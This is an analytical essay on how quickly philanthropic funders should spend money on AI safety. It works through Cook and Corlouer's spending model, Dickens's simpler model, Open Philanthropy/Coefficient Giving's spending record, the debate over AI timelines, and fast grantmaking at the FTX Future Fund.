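The funder starts with $4 billion. The growth rate *r* starts at 20% a year, because new donors had been joining the cause, and falls towards 8.5%, about the historical return on shares.

Spending on research adds to a stock of useful research, *K*. With Cook's best guesses for the parameters,

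d*K*/d*t* = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*K*.

With this exponent, doubling the yearly research budget produces only 23% more research. The second term accounts for old research becoming irrelevant as AI changes. About half of it is still useful after 23 years.

The stock of influence, *I*, behaves differently:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) *b*^0.2 *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

Influence fades much faster than research, with a half-life of under three years. People who already have some find it easier to gain more, which is why *I* also appears in the first term. The factor *c*(*t*) falls as more people compete to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that in 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as it had in 2015, and that the figure would eventually fall to 2%.

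The two stocks combine into preparedness, *Z*:

*Z* = (*wK*^0.3 + (1 − *w*)*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3),

where *w* is the importance of research. Research can partly make up for a lack of influence, but a balance of both works better. A brilliant safety technique does little good if no AI company will use it.

Preparedness then determines the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*Z* − *Z*₀))).

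This is an S-shaped curve. At very low preparedness, a little more hardly helps. Near *Z*₀ each improvement matters a great deal, and beyond it the gains become small again. The number *l* sets how steep the curve is. (The published page leaves out the reciprocal, which would give probabilities above 1, and has the wrong sign on the decay of influence. The equations here follow the written explanations.)

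Finally, the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability of arrival at that date, *f*(*t*), and adds up the results:

*U* = ∫₀^∞ *q*(*t*) *f*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*.

The last factor takes off 2% a year to account for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. A computer then searches for the spending path with the highest *U*.

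### The rates they found

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average yearly spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The gain is the relative improvement in *U* over spending a constant 4% a year, so a 39% gain could mean a rise from 20% to about 28%.

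| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year; gain 38% | 30% a year; gain 39% | 35% a year; gain 12% |
| 2040 | 18% a year; gain 18% | 12% a year; gain 15% | 6–8% a year; gain 6% |
| 2050 | 15% a year; gain 12% | 10% a year; gain 12% | 5–9% a year; gain 2% |

(The ranges appear because their text gives different figures in different places.)

All of these rates are higher than the community's spending at the time, which they estimated at no more than 3% a year. They concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The money went roughly equally to research and influence.

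Timelines matter most when the problem is hard, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If success needs far more preparedness than the field has, and AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow until it can pay for a serious attempt. If AGI is close, the funder doesn't have time for that and has to buy whatever preparedness is available.

Some results go against the obvious advice to spend quickly if timelines are short and save if they are long. Even with a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan can involve heavy early spending if influence is essential and will soon become much more expensive. With a 2030 median, it can make sense to save for the chance that AGI arrives late, but only under fairly unusual conditions: success must be very unlikely at first and much more likely after a few decades of work, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little.

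The rates in this table are for October 2022, when a 2030 median was about eight years away, so a reader in late 2026 can't simply look up a median date and copy the rate. Kokotajlo's 2030 median in March 2026 was only four years away, so the best rate for someone who shares it is probably higher than the rate in the table's first row. Ord's median of 2038 was 12 years away, which falls between the table's first two rows.

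### When the inputs are uncertain

The rates in the table assume that each input is known exactly. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and used it to look for plans that did well on average. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

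These figures are more useful to a funder than the headline 35%, because no funder knows how hard AI safety is or when AGI will arrive. They still supported faster spending in 2022, but the recommended increase was much smaller. Cook ran few samples and called the results preliminary. The simulation also assumed that the funder might get a clear warning just before AGI and could spend some of the remaining money then. Cook expected higher spending rates without that assumption.

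The original model could also include such a warning, which the field calls a fire alarm. *U* rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of the money during a six-month warning, and by 56% if they could spend 20% over a year. Surprisingly, including a warning also raised the best spending rate before it.

Funders shouldn't rely on these two figures, because they depend on the units of money. Cook gave emergency research an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3 to represent worse returns. That works if amounts are in millions of dollars, since 400^0.05 is much smaller than 400^0.3. But if the same $400 million is entered as 0.4 billion, the lower exponent gives the larger result, and emergency research looks better than ordinary research. This problem doesn't affect the main results, which assume no warning, or the simulation, which used the same exponent before and after the warning.

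### A simpler model with slower spending

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If total research hasn't reached some unknown threshold when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it has, AGI is friendly and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

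With a median AGI date of about 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still had not arrived. With a median 100 years away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Shorter timelines also led to faster spending in Dickens's model, but the rates were far lower than in Cook and Corlouer's. One important reason is that money left over when AGI arrives is still valuable in Dickens's model, so spending it on safety has a cost even in the last year, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model it is worthless. Leftover money was also worthless in an earlier version of Dickens's model, and there the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once.

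The better assumption depends partly on the funder. A foundation that works only on AI safety may have little use for money afterwards, especially if AI transforms the economy. A donor who also cares about poverty or animal welfare could give each dollar to those causes instead. But that donor should first decide how much to give to AI safety in total, and then how quickly to give it. Dickens notes that otherwise, valuing other causes can lead to a low spending rate.

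People are often scarcer than money, so choosing between direct work and building capacity may matter more than choosing between spending and investing. In reply to a reader, Dickens tried modelling labour as money that earns 20% a year when used for recruitment and training. With a median timeline of 2050 and only 1% of the necessary labour available at the start, the best plan was to build capacity and do no direct research until 2050. He was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

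Cook and Corlouer's second model estimates how fast the community should use up its capacity, which includes skills, people and trust as well as money, on immediate safety work. They call this "crunching". In the model, the best rate is 5–10% of capacity a year if the median timeline is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. These rates are much lower than the rates for money because the model assumes that capacity grows by 40% a year at first. A community that accepts this reasoning should spend its money faster than it uses up its people, which is another argument against overwork.

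### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends on timelines, funders may want to pay for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate how much funders would gain from them. It compared a short timeline with a median of 2027 to a medium one with a median of 2039, taken from Metaculus.

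A funder who was nearly certain of the medium timeline and then correctly switched to the short one improved their chance of success by about 40% (35% in Cook's detailed example). Switching correctly in the other direction improved it by about 20%. These relative gains are about as large as the gain from replacing the community's 2022 spending rate with the best one.

It is less clear which error is worse. The example suggests that a funder loses more by wrongly expecting AGI to arrive late. But Cook reports that, across a wider range of cases, the largest gains went to funders who were wrongly confident in short timelines, especially when AI safety was hard. These funders had spent money they could never recover.

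Smaller corrections, such as moving between 40% and 60% confidence in the short timeline, gained the funder very little. In Cook's mixtures of the two timelines, going from 40% to 60% moves the median date from about 2031 to about 2029. In the two-period example, too, a funder who mistakes a 40% chance of early arrival for a 60% one, or the reverse, loses less than 2% of the value, because small changes near the best budget hardly matter.

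A funder who is already uncertain about timelines therefore has little reason to adjust the budget for every new forecast. But a large change in spending could be worthwhile for a funder who had been confident that AI was far away and then fully accepted Lifland's November 2026 revision, which moved his median by about three years. Someone who already gave early arrival a 50% chance would learn much less from that revision.

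Forecasts are most valuable to people with extreme views, but these people may be the least interested in checking their views. Cook also argued that the community was spending too little in 2022, even from the perspective of someone with medium timelines. If so, another donor could safely give more without knowing which timeline was right. Whether that is still true depends on how much funders spend now.

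### Assumptions that could change the answer

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and most of them are guesses. Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The 90% confidence interval for the exponent on research spending ran from 0.1 to 0.6, which means that doubling the budget would produce between 7% and 52% more research. Cook and Corlouer found that weaker diminishing returns (a higher exponent) favour faster spending, so this guess alone could change the best spending rate considerably.

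The model also keeps the returns to spending the same every year, but funders may run out of good projects or of staff who can assess them. Cook and Corlouer thought early grants could create more places to spend money later, which would be a reason to increase spending gradually. In their equations, extra money always produces some benefit. If rushed grants damage a field's reputation or support harmful projects, the benefit could be negative, and the best spending rates would be lower.

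They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety work that universities, governments or AI companies would do without philanthropic money. If those groups would eventually solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. If they would do very little, the model is roughly right. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more time these groups have to contribute, so the results for long timelines are the least reliable.

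If AI systems can do some of the safety research and make it much cheaper just before AGI arrives, a dollar saved for that period could buy far more research than a dollar spent today. But a funder would need to recognise when that period had begun and have people ready to direct the work. Taylor and MacAskill point out that skilled people could be the scarce resource if AI arrives by 2027.

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that spending cannot change when AGI arrives. But money spent on policy might delay it, which would give every other project more time. They doubted that philanthropists could delay AGI much if it were going to arrive early, and thought a delay more plausible if it were going to arrive later. Including this effect would probably increase the share of money that should go to influence.

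The report's largest error was in how much money it assumed was available. It estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion and that about 15% of it was available for AI safety, which it rounded to at least $4 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held $17 billion of the $32.3 billion, and he lost his fortune within weeks of the report's publication.

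Bankman-Fried's share was more than half of the community's estimated capital and accounted for most of its growth. The capital grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, or about 18% a year. Without his share, it grew only 6% a year, far below the 20% that Cook used as a starting rate. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, slower growth and less capital each lowered the best spending rate, but with slower growth it was still higher than the community's actual rate.

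The collapse also shows that saved money can be lost. In the two-period example with *p* = 0.2, adding a 20% chance that the savings disappear raises the best share to spend now from 51% to 62%. Funders can reduce that risk more directly by diversifying their investments, while keeping the option to give later.

### Spending rates for early, middle and late arrival

The models average over arrival dates, so they don't show how each plan would turn out for a particular date. The much simpler calculation below assumes that a funder gives away a fixed share of their capital at the start of each year from 2027, and that the rest earns 8.5% a year. Research output has Cook's exponent of 0.3, and research never becomes outdated. The table sets the output of the 5% plan at 100 for each arrival date.

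| Share given each year | Research if AI arrives at the end of 2028 | End of 2035 | End of 2046 | Capital left at the end of 2035, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86 | 88 | 91 | 158% |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 131% |
| 12% | 129 | 119 | 105 | 66% |
| 35% | 170 | 118 | 72 | 4% |

In the early case, giving 35% a year produces about a third more research than giving 12%. In the middle case, the two plans produce almost the same amount if AI arrives at the end of 2035, and the faster plan produces more if AI arrives sooner. In the late case, the faster plan produces about a third less, because the funder has almost nothing left after 2035. Giving 3% a year produces less than giving 5% or 12% in every case.

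The 12% plan is a reasonable compromise under these assumptions. Its disadvantage in the early case grows if returns diminish more slowly. With square-root returns, the 35% plan would produce 59% more research than the 12% plan by the end of 2028.

The choice between the two plans also depends on how valuable extra research is. Suppose AI will arrive either at the end of 2028 or at the end of 2046. If every unit of research does the same amount of good, a funder should be about 90% sure of the earlier date before giving 35% a year. If each percentage increase in total research does the same amount of good, as the usual logarithmic assumption implies, about 57% is enough. Someone with Ord's forecast, which gives early arrival a little under a 10% chance, should choose the slower plan under either assumption. For someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast of 35–65% before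 2028, the choice could depend on the assumption.

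## How fast AI safety funders have spent

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested, and became the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics have long said that it spends too slowly on AI, and its leaders now partly agree.

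### Spending from 2015 to 2026

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the field at first had too few people and too little idea of what to do. Coefficient Giving mostly paid for training programmes and new research centres.

Yearly totals before 2024 are hard to reconstruct. In 2023 a forum user estimated from recent grants that at most $150 million had gone to AI risk in the past year. Coefficient Giving has since published its own figures. The broader totals in the table come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the figures for technical research come from Berger's letter.

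| Year | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building | Share of $20 billion | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | 1.8% | 12% |
| 2026 | Not given | On track for over $1 billion | 5% | 33% |

The two shares are rough. The same forum user assumed the funder could eventually spend at least $20 billion on all causes. Applying Cook and Corlouer's 15% share for AI safety to that sum gives $3 billion. If $3 billion is about right, the 2026 pace is close to the fastest in their model, and the funder will need a larger AI budget or new donors to keep it up.

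These sums are commitments, some covering several years. Epoch AI's latest grant is $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, a technical lab, will receive more than $70 million over two. The grantees' spending is therefore rising more slowly than the committed totals.

In March 2026 Berger warned that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

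### Saving or unable to spend

A funder may spend slowly because it is saving on purpose, or because it can't find enough good projects and people to assess them. Open Philanthropy has spent slowly for both reasons, but the shortage of projects and assessors mattered more.

In the interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger said that the team working on the long-term future was spending well below its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. A funder that wanted to save would set a small budget rather than set a larger one and miss it.

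In 2023 Open Philanthropy said its spending on AI safety was low mainly because it lacked staff. It was trying to hire but could not find enough qualified candidates. The following year, its search for a senior technical grantmaker failed. In his review of 2024, Berger wrote that technical spending had been "too slow" and that the team was catching up.

Hiring was only part of his explanation. Past technical grants had disappointed the funder, and he thinks it was too slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. More staff might not have corrected that error of judgement.

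Some of the restraint was deliberate. Moskovitz and Tuna planned to give their money away within their lifetimes, which allows a much slower pace than a three-year timeline would. In 2023 the funder also decided to keep a recently raised standard for grants, so it turned down some projects it would once have supported. In early 2025 Berger said it was still an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. A year later he said Good Ventures was eager to do so.

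A staff shortage is also partly a choice, because a funder can give away more money per hour of staff time. Coefficient Giving has since done this by making larger grants, shortening its investigations and requiring fewer approvals. Its commitments to AI work grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while its total staff grew from nearly 150 to about 180.

Coefficient Giving might not have been able to do the same in 2023, because large grants are easier to justify when an organisation has a record to examine, and Redwood and Epoch had built up several more years of work by 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time remains the main limit on its impact, even after these changes.

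### Did long timelines lead the funder astray?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, offered another explanation in December 2025. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AI much too late and had badly underestimated the chance that it would destroy humanity. He believed these views had determined where the money went. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

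His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation was needed to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the size of the human brain or the computation involved in evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, with a median date of about 2050.

Yudkowsky thought the comparisons were invalid. He told Cotra that neither of them knew when AI would arrive, but that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He blames the funder more than he blames Cotra, because it sponsored the work and relied on it.

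Some replies accepted his account of the funder's beliefs. A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the funder's overall view in 2020 was roughly a 30-year median for AI's arrival and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher thought this had little effect on technical grants, since people usually prefer to work on scenarios where AI arrives early because they expect to have more influence in them. Another reply said most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at AI arriving within 30 years.

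In 2016, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that this belief was important to how highly he prioritised AI safety.

According to a long reply, evidently by Karnofsky himself, in November 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He now gives it more than a 50% chance of arriving by about 2031. Although his timelines were longer then, he spent much of his time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He thinks people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts if their plans work under many different forecasts.

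These replies are fairly convincing about which projects the funder chose, but less so about how much it spent. Karnofsky's 2021 median of 2060 was 39 years away, which corresponds to a constant yearly chance of arrival of about 1.8%. A median at the end of 2031, seen from the start of 2026, corresponds to about 11%. Under the logarithmic formula, those are also the best yearly spending rates for a perfectly patient funder. So a funder could choose its projects with early arrival in mind and still spend several times too slowly because it thought early arrival unlikely.

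Karnofsky doesn't wish the funder had given out more money, even assuming AGI is now a year away. He recalls that people with the shortest timelines wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and that some treated spending money as a goal in itself. He thinks following their advice would often have produced worse results.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was about Open Philanthropy's influence. He compared the funder to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While someone else is urging the passengers towards the lifeboats, the man announces that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within the week. The passengers might have been safer without him. One defender answered that Open Philanthropy was among the few organisations doing anything about the possibility of AI arriving early, though neither side could show what would have happened without the funder.

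The charge against Oxford is weaker. A reply apparently written by Toby Ord, posted on another forum in response to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, describes a 2017 exercise with eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. But this doesn't show that the people with earlier dates controlled Open Philanthropy's grants.

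People also disagree about whether Cotra's forecast was bad. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or by 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, the economy would double about every three years. One participant replied that a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for that milestone. Yudkowsky's informal remarks, including a bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, suggested a date of 2028 to 2030. Another participant calculated that Cotra will have been closer than Yudkowsky if sufficiently powerful AI arrives after 2037.

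Cotra's report was also much less complacent than most opinion at the time. It predicted $1 billion training runs by 2025. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that in 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo worked through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of around 2030. He found the model useful because it let him do this. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that people could use the model to justify whatever date they already believed.

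The funder's best-documented mistake was that its technical spending was too slow in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable. This mistake doesn't clearly support either side, because long timelines can't fully explain it but may have contributed earlier. An organisation that expects AI around 2050 has little reason to train a large grantmaking team in 2018, so it will be short of experienced staff if its forecast changes.

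### What earlier money could have bought

More spending in the first few years would probably not have produced much research, because the field had few projects ready for funding and researchers could not test their ideas on systems like today's large language models. The case for spending more on training is stronger, because money saved since 2017 cannot now buy the years of experience people would have gained. Someone who entered the field in 2017 could have had nine years of experience by 2026 and helped to ease the shortage of supervisors.

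MATS shows what a small early grant could do. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by some Stanford students, which later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

If the funder had instead invested the $250,000 at 8.5% a year, it would have grown to about $440,000 by 2026. That would support roughly 30 people for three months at MATS's present stipend of $5,000 a month. The comparison overstates the benefit of early giving, because MATS received much more money later and many other small grants led nowhere. Berger says perhaps 1% of grants in his style of grantmaking may produce the value of the whole portfolio. But if the funder had made several times as many grants like this one, it would have needed only a few more successes to do better than by investing the money.

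Saving also brought gains. For example, $100 million invested at 8.5% a year from the start of 2016 would be worth about $245 million at the end of 2026, though Good Ventures' actual returns may have been very different. Part of the gain would go on higher pay, because AI companies now offer some of the people safety funders want to hire millions of dollars a year.

The more recent delay is easier to put in numbers. Suppose the funder had committed $351 million in 2024 instead of $168 million, and had paid for the extra $183 million by spending less in 2026. With two years of growth at 8.5%, that would have taken about $215 million from a 2026 budget of $1 billion. Using Cook's exponent of 0.3, research output is proportional to:

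- 168^0.3 = 4.65 in 2024 as it happened, or 351^0.3 = 5.80 with the extra money;
- 1,000^0.3 = 7.94 in 2026 as planned, or 785^0.3 = 7.39 with less.

The gain of 1.15 in 2024 is about twice the loss of 0.56 in 2026. This follows from diminishing returns and doesn't depend on short timelines.

But if better AI models had made safety research twice as productive by 2026, the gain and the loss would be about equal. The calculation also assumes that staff could have found another $183 million of projects in 2024 that were as good as the usual relationship implies. If they would have had to fund poor ones, the loss from waiting was smaller than calculated.

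How much the delay matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by the end of 2028, organisations that received their first large grants in 2026 will have had about two years to hire people and produce results, and the slow start may be among the field's most damaging mistakes. If it arrives in the early 2030s, the field will have lost some growth that faster spending can partly replace. If it arrives after 2035, the delay will probably look minor, and the funder will have avoided paying for some research that soon became obsolete.

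### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Existing funders may soon control only a small part of the available money. At an event hosted by the magazine Asterisk in July 2026, Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders at perhaps $400 billion, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $40 billion annually, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

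Berger stressed that both inputs are very uncertain, since the total depends on the value of two volatile companies. Reich doubted that people would give so quickly, saying that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year and that many new donors will put their money into donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charity. The funds' managers earn fees on whatever stays invested.

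| Share given each year | With $200 billion | With $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, the top of Reich's range for wealthy people | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for a US private foundation | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 10%, the rate behind the $40 billion estimate | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 20%, a common figure for donor-advised funds | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Reich also argued that people who believe AGI will soon bring abundance should give their money sooner, because they should expect fewer good uses for it afterwards. If they don't, he suggested, they lack the courage to act on their beliefs.

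Much of this money will go to other causes, but even 5% of $40 billion would give AI safety $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI work in 2026.

Berger concludes that donors with cash should spend faster now. They can fill the best gaps before the new donors arrive and help organisations grow large enough to use the later money well. This argument holds even if AI is decades away, provided that the new money comes. If the two companies' shares collapse first, charities that expanded in expectation of the money may have to lay off staff. Charities relying on the FTX Future Fund faced a similar problem in 2022. Berger leads an organisation that wants to advise the new donors, so he isn't a disinterested judge of how much they will need its help.

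### The OpenAI Foundation

Roughly half of the $400 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. It has promised to give away $25 billion eventually, and at least $1 billion in 2026. When it announced the $1 billion, its stake in OpenAI was worth over $150 billion, so the planned giving was less than 0.7% of its assets. The 5% payout required of private foundations would have been $7.5 billion. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity, although Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation.

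One critic argued on a forum that this is too slow whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing, its foundation will accumulate money much faster than it gives it away. If OpenAI builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, the foundation will be very rich but may no longer be able to affect the outcome. And if the shares crash, the foundation will have missed its chance to give away money it no longer has.

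Another forum user replied that charities might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today. The same growth would turn the foundation's $150 billion into $15 trillion. The critic answered that the foundation could give $20 billion a year in the meantime and still lose only a small fraction of its final wealth. With that growth, the loss would be about 11% if it gave at the end of each year and 25% if it gave at the start.

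That is affordable, but it would still mean forgoing at least $1.7 trillion to give $120 billion earlier. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly returns diminish. Under the logarithmic formula, a foundation that saw a 10% chance each year of its money becoming useless should give away $15 billion a year, however fast its shares were rising. A rate of 0.7% would suit a foundation that expected to wait about a century.

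Slow spending is easier to excuse in a foundation's first year than in its fifth. Coefficient Giving directed about $4 billion across all its causes between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. One reply to the critic therefore called for the new foundation to commit publicly to raising its spending to 5% of assets by 2028. Even this may be too slow if the foundation expects transformative AI by then, but its board members' timelines are mostly unknown.

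### Waiting while holding AI shares

The usual models of patient giving assume that savings grow at a rate unrelated to when AI arrives. But Anthropic and OpenAI shares will probably rise most if AI advances quickly, and people with most of their wealth in those shares may then have little time to spend the gains well.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares rise to five times their current value in the fast case and fall by half in the slow one, while a diversified fund grows by 30% in both. Suppose also each dollar spent in the fast case does only a tenth as much good as it does today, because there is no time to hire people or build organisations.

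| Use of one dollar | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold a diversified fund | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Hold AI shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AI shares have the highest expected price, at $2.75 compared with $1.30 for the diversified fund, but they do the least good. Holding them would beat spending now, however, if a late dollar in the fast case did at least 30% as much good as a dollar today. That could happen if AI labour makes late safety research cheap, in which case the shares would pay out when the field most needed money.

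Employees may have to wait anyway, because they often can't sell shares in a private company until it arranges a sale or goes public. Until then, they can prepare by choosing causes and advisers.

Concentrated holdings also create conflicts of interest. A donor whose fortune depends on an AI company has a financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development, and charities that hope for the donor's money have a reason to keep quiet about the idea. One forum user admitted that a 3% rise in their investments made them happier than hearing that AI was further away than they had thought.

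Some people who help shape the field's opinions have these conflicts. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns equity in OpenAI and significant equity in Anthropic, and he doesn't claim that his views are unaffected. In 2016 he named Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, as one of the advisers he had consulted most about AI. These ties don't show that anyone's advice is wrong, but a shareholder who recommends patience may profit from that advice, so charities should say how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI companies.

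Donors can reduce both problems by selling some of their shares when allowed and diversifying what they don't give away immediately. They would give up part of the gain if AI advances quickly, so donors who think a last-minute safety effort could use the money well have a reason to keep some shares.

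## Quick grants with light vetting

How quickly a funder decides on grants is separate from how much it gives each year. A large foundation may spend months checking a grant, while the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026, aims to answer applicants quickly but started with only about $1 million.

A quick decision lets a good project start sooner, but a funder in a hurry usually checks less and may pay for projects that achieve nothing or do harm. Short timelines are a reason to decide quickly, though a weaker one than they may seem.

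### What a few weeks of checking cost

Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a grant does no good after that. Delaying the grant by *t* years multiplies its expected value by 0.8^*t*. Four weeks of vetting reduces that value by 1 − 0.8^(4/52), or about 1.7%, and six months reduces it by about 11%. Even if the yearly chance were 50%, four weeks would reduce it by only about 5%.

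A four-week review is worthwhile if it improves the funder's grants by slightly more than 1.7%. Replacing one worthless project in every 50 with an average one would be enough. A six-month review would have to improve the grants by about 12%.

The next table gives the loss for particular arrival dates, assuming that a project would otherwise start at the beginning of 2027 and do the same amount of good each year until AI arrives.

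| AI arrives | Lost to a four-week review | Lost to a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 3.8% | 25% |
| End of 2029 | 2.6% | 17% |
| End of 2035 | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| End of 2046 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

A short review uses little of the time remaining before any date in the table. A six-month review uses a large share of that time in the early case, though an acceptable share in the late one.

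These figures assume that the opportunity will still exist when the review ends. If there is a 10% chance that the applicant takes another job during the four weeks, the review has to improve the grants by about 13%. If a government stops accepting comments on a new rule next Friday, a grant to write comments is worthless after a four-week review. Deadlines like these can justify skipping a review even if AI is decades away. A funder can ask applicants when they need an answer and speed up only the urgent decisions.

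Having plenty of money is another reason to check less. Suppose that out of 100 applications, one will succeed and 99 will achieve nothing. A four-week review rejects half of the failures, but has a 10% chance of rejecting the success too. Funding everything produces one success. Reviewing first produces 0.9 × 0.983, or about 0.88 expected successes, for half the money. If the funder can spend the other half on equally promising applications, it can expect almost 1.8 successes. If it has run out of applications, the review only lowers its expected successes from 1 to 0.88. But if some projects are harmful, stopping them is valuable however rich the funder is.

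### The FTX Future Fund

The best-known attempt to make grants quickly was the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried. When it launched in late February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and said it could give up to $1 billion. Its main goal for the year was to test grantmaking methods that would still work on a very large scale.

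The fund held an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply, and it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. It also tried regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion. The fund hoped these regrantors would know of promising projects that its small staff would never hear about.

The FTX Future Fund gave each regrantor between $100,000 and a few million dollars to use within about six months. Regrantors found projects, dealt with the recipients and sent recommendations to the fund. Staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and expected to approve a grant if they found no problems. According to *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund would pay regrantors based on the quality and volume of their grants, with part of the pay depending on whether the fund later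 chose to support the same projects itself.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund, run by Nick Beckstead, made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Usual decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | $0.4 million | About two weeks |
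| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $0.2 million | Within 72 hours |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | Not given |

Regranting was the quickest method and produced most of the grants, but it distributed less than a quarter of the money. More than half went to 25 projects chosen by staff, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker. AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and $20 million, about 15% of the money. The fund's record is therefore mostly evidence about quick grants in general rather than quick grants for AI safety.

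The team's best example of the value of speed is a grant to a law student. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full-time. The student also had an offer from a law firm and needed to decide. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he took it. The grant was urgent because of the law firm's offer, and it would have been just as urgent if AI were 50 years away.

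### Why the fund moved so quickly

Short timelines were probably not the main reason. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's views on AI. The announcement gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. It defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap systems able to do any human job would.

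A 20% chance over 20 years is about 1.1% a year. On that forecast, a four-week review would lose less than 0.1% of a grant's value, so AI timelines gave the fund almost no reason to skip the review. But Beckstead added that he couldn't rule out AGI within 5 to 10 years. He also said the figures were his own and didn't necessarily reflect the views of his colleagues or the donors, some of whom may have expected AI much sooner.

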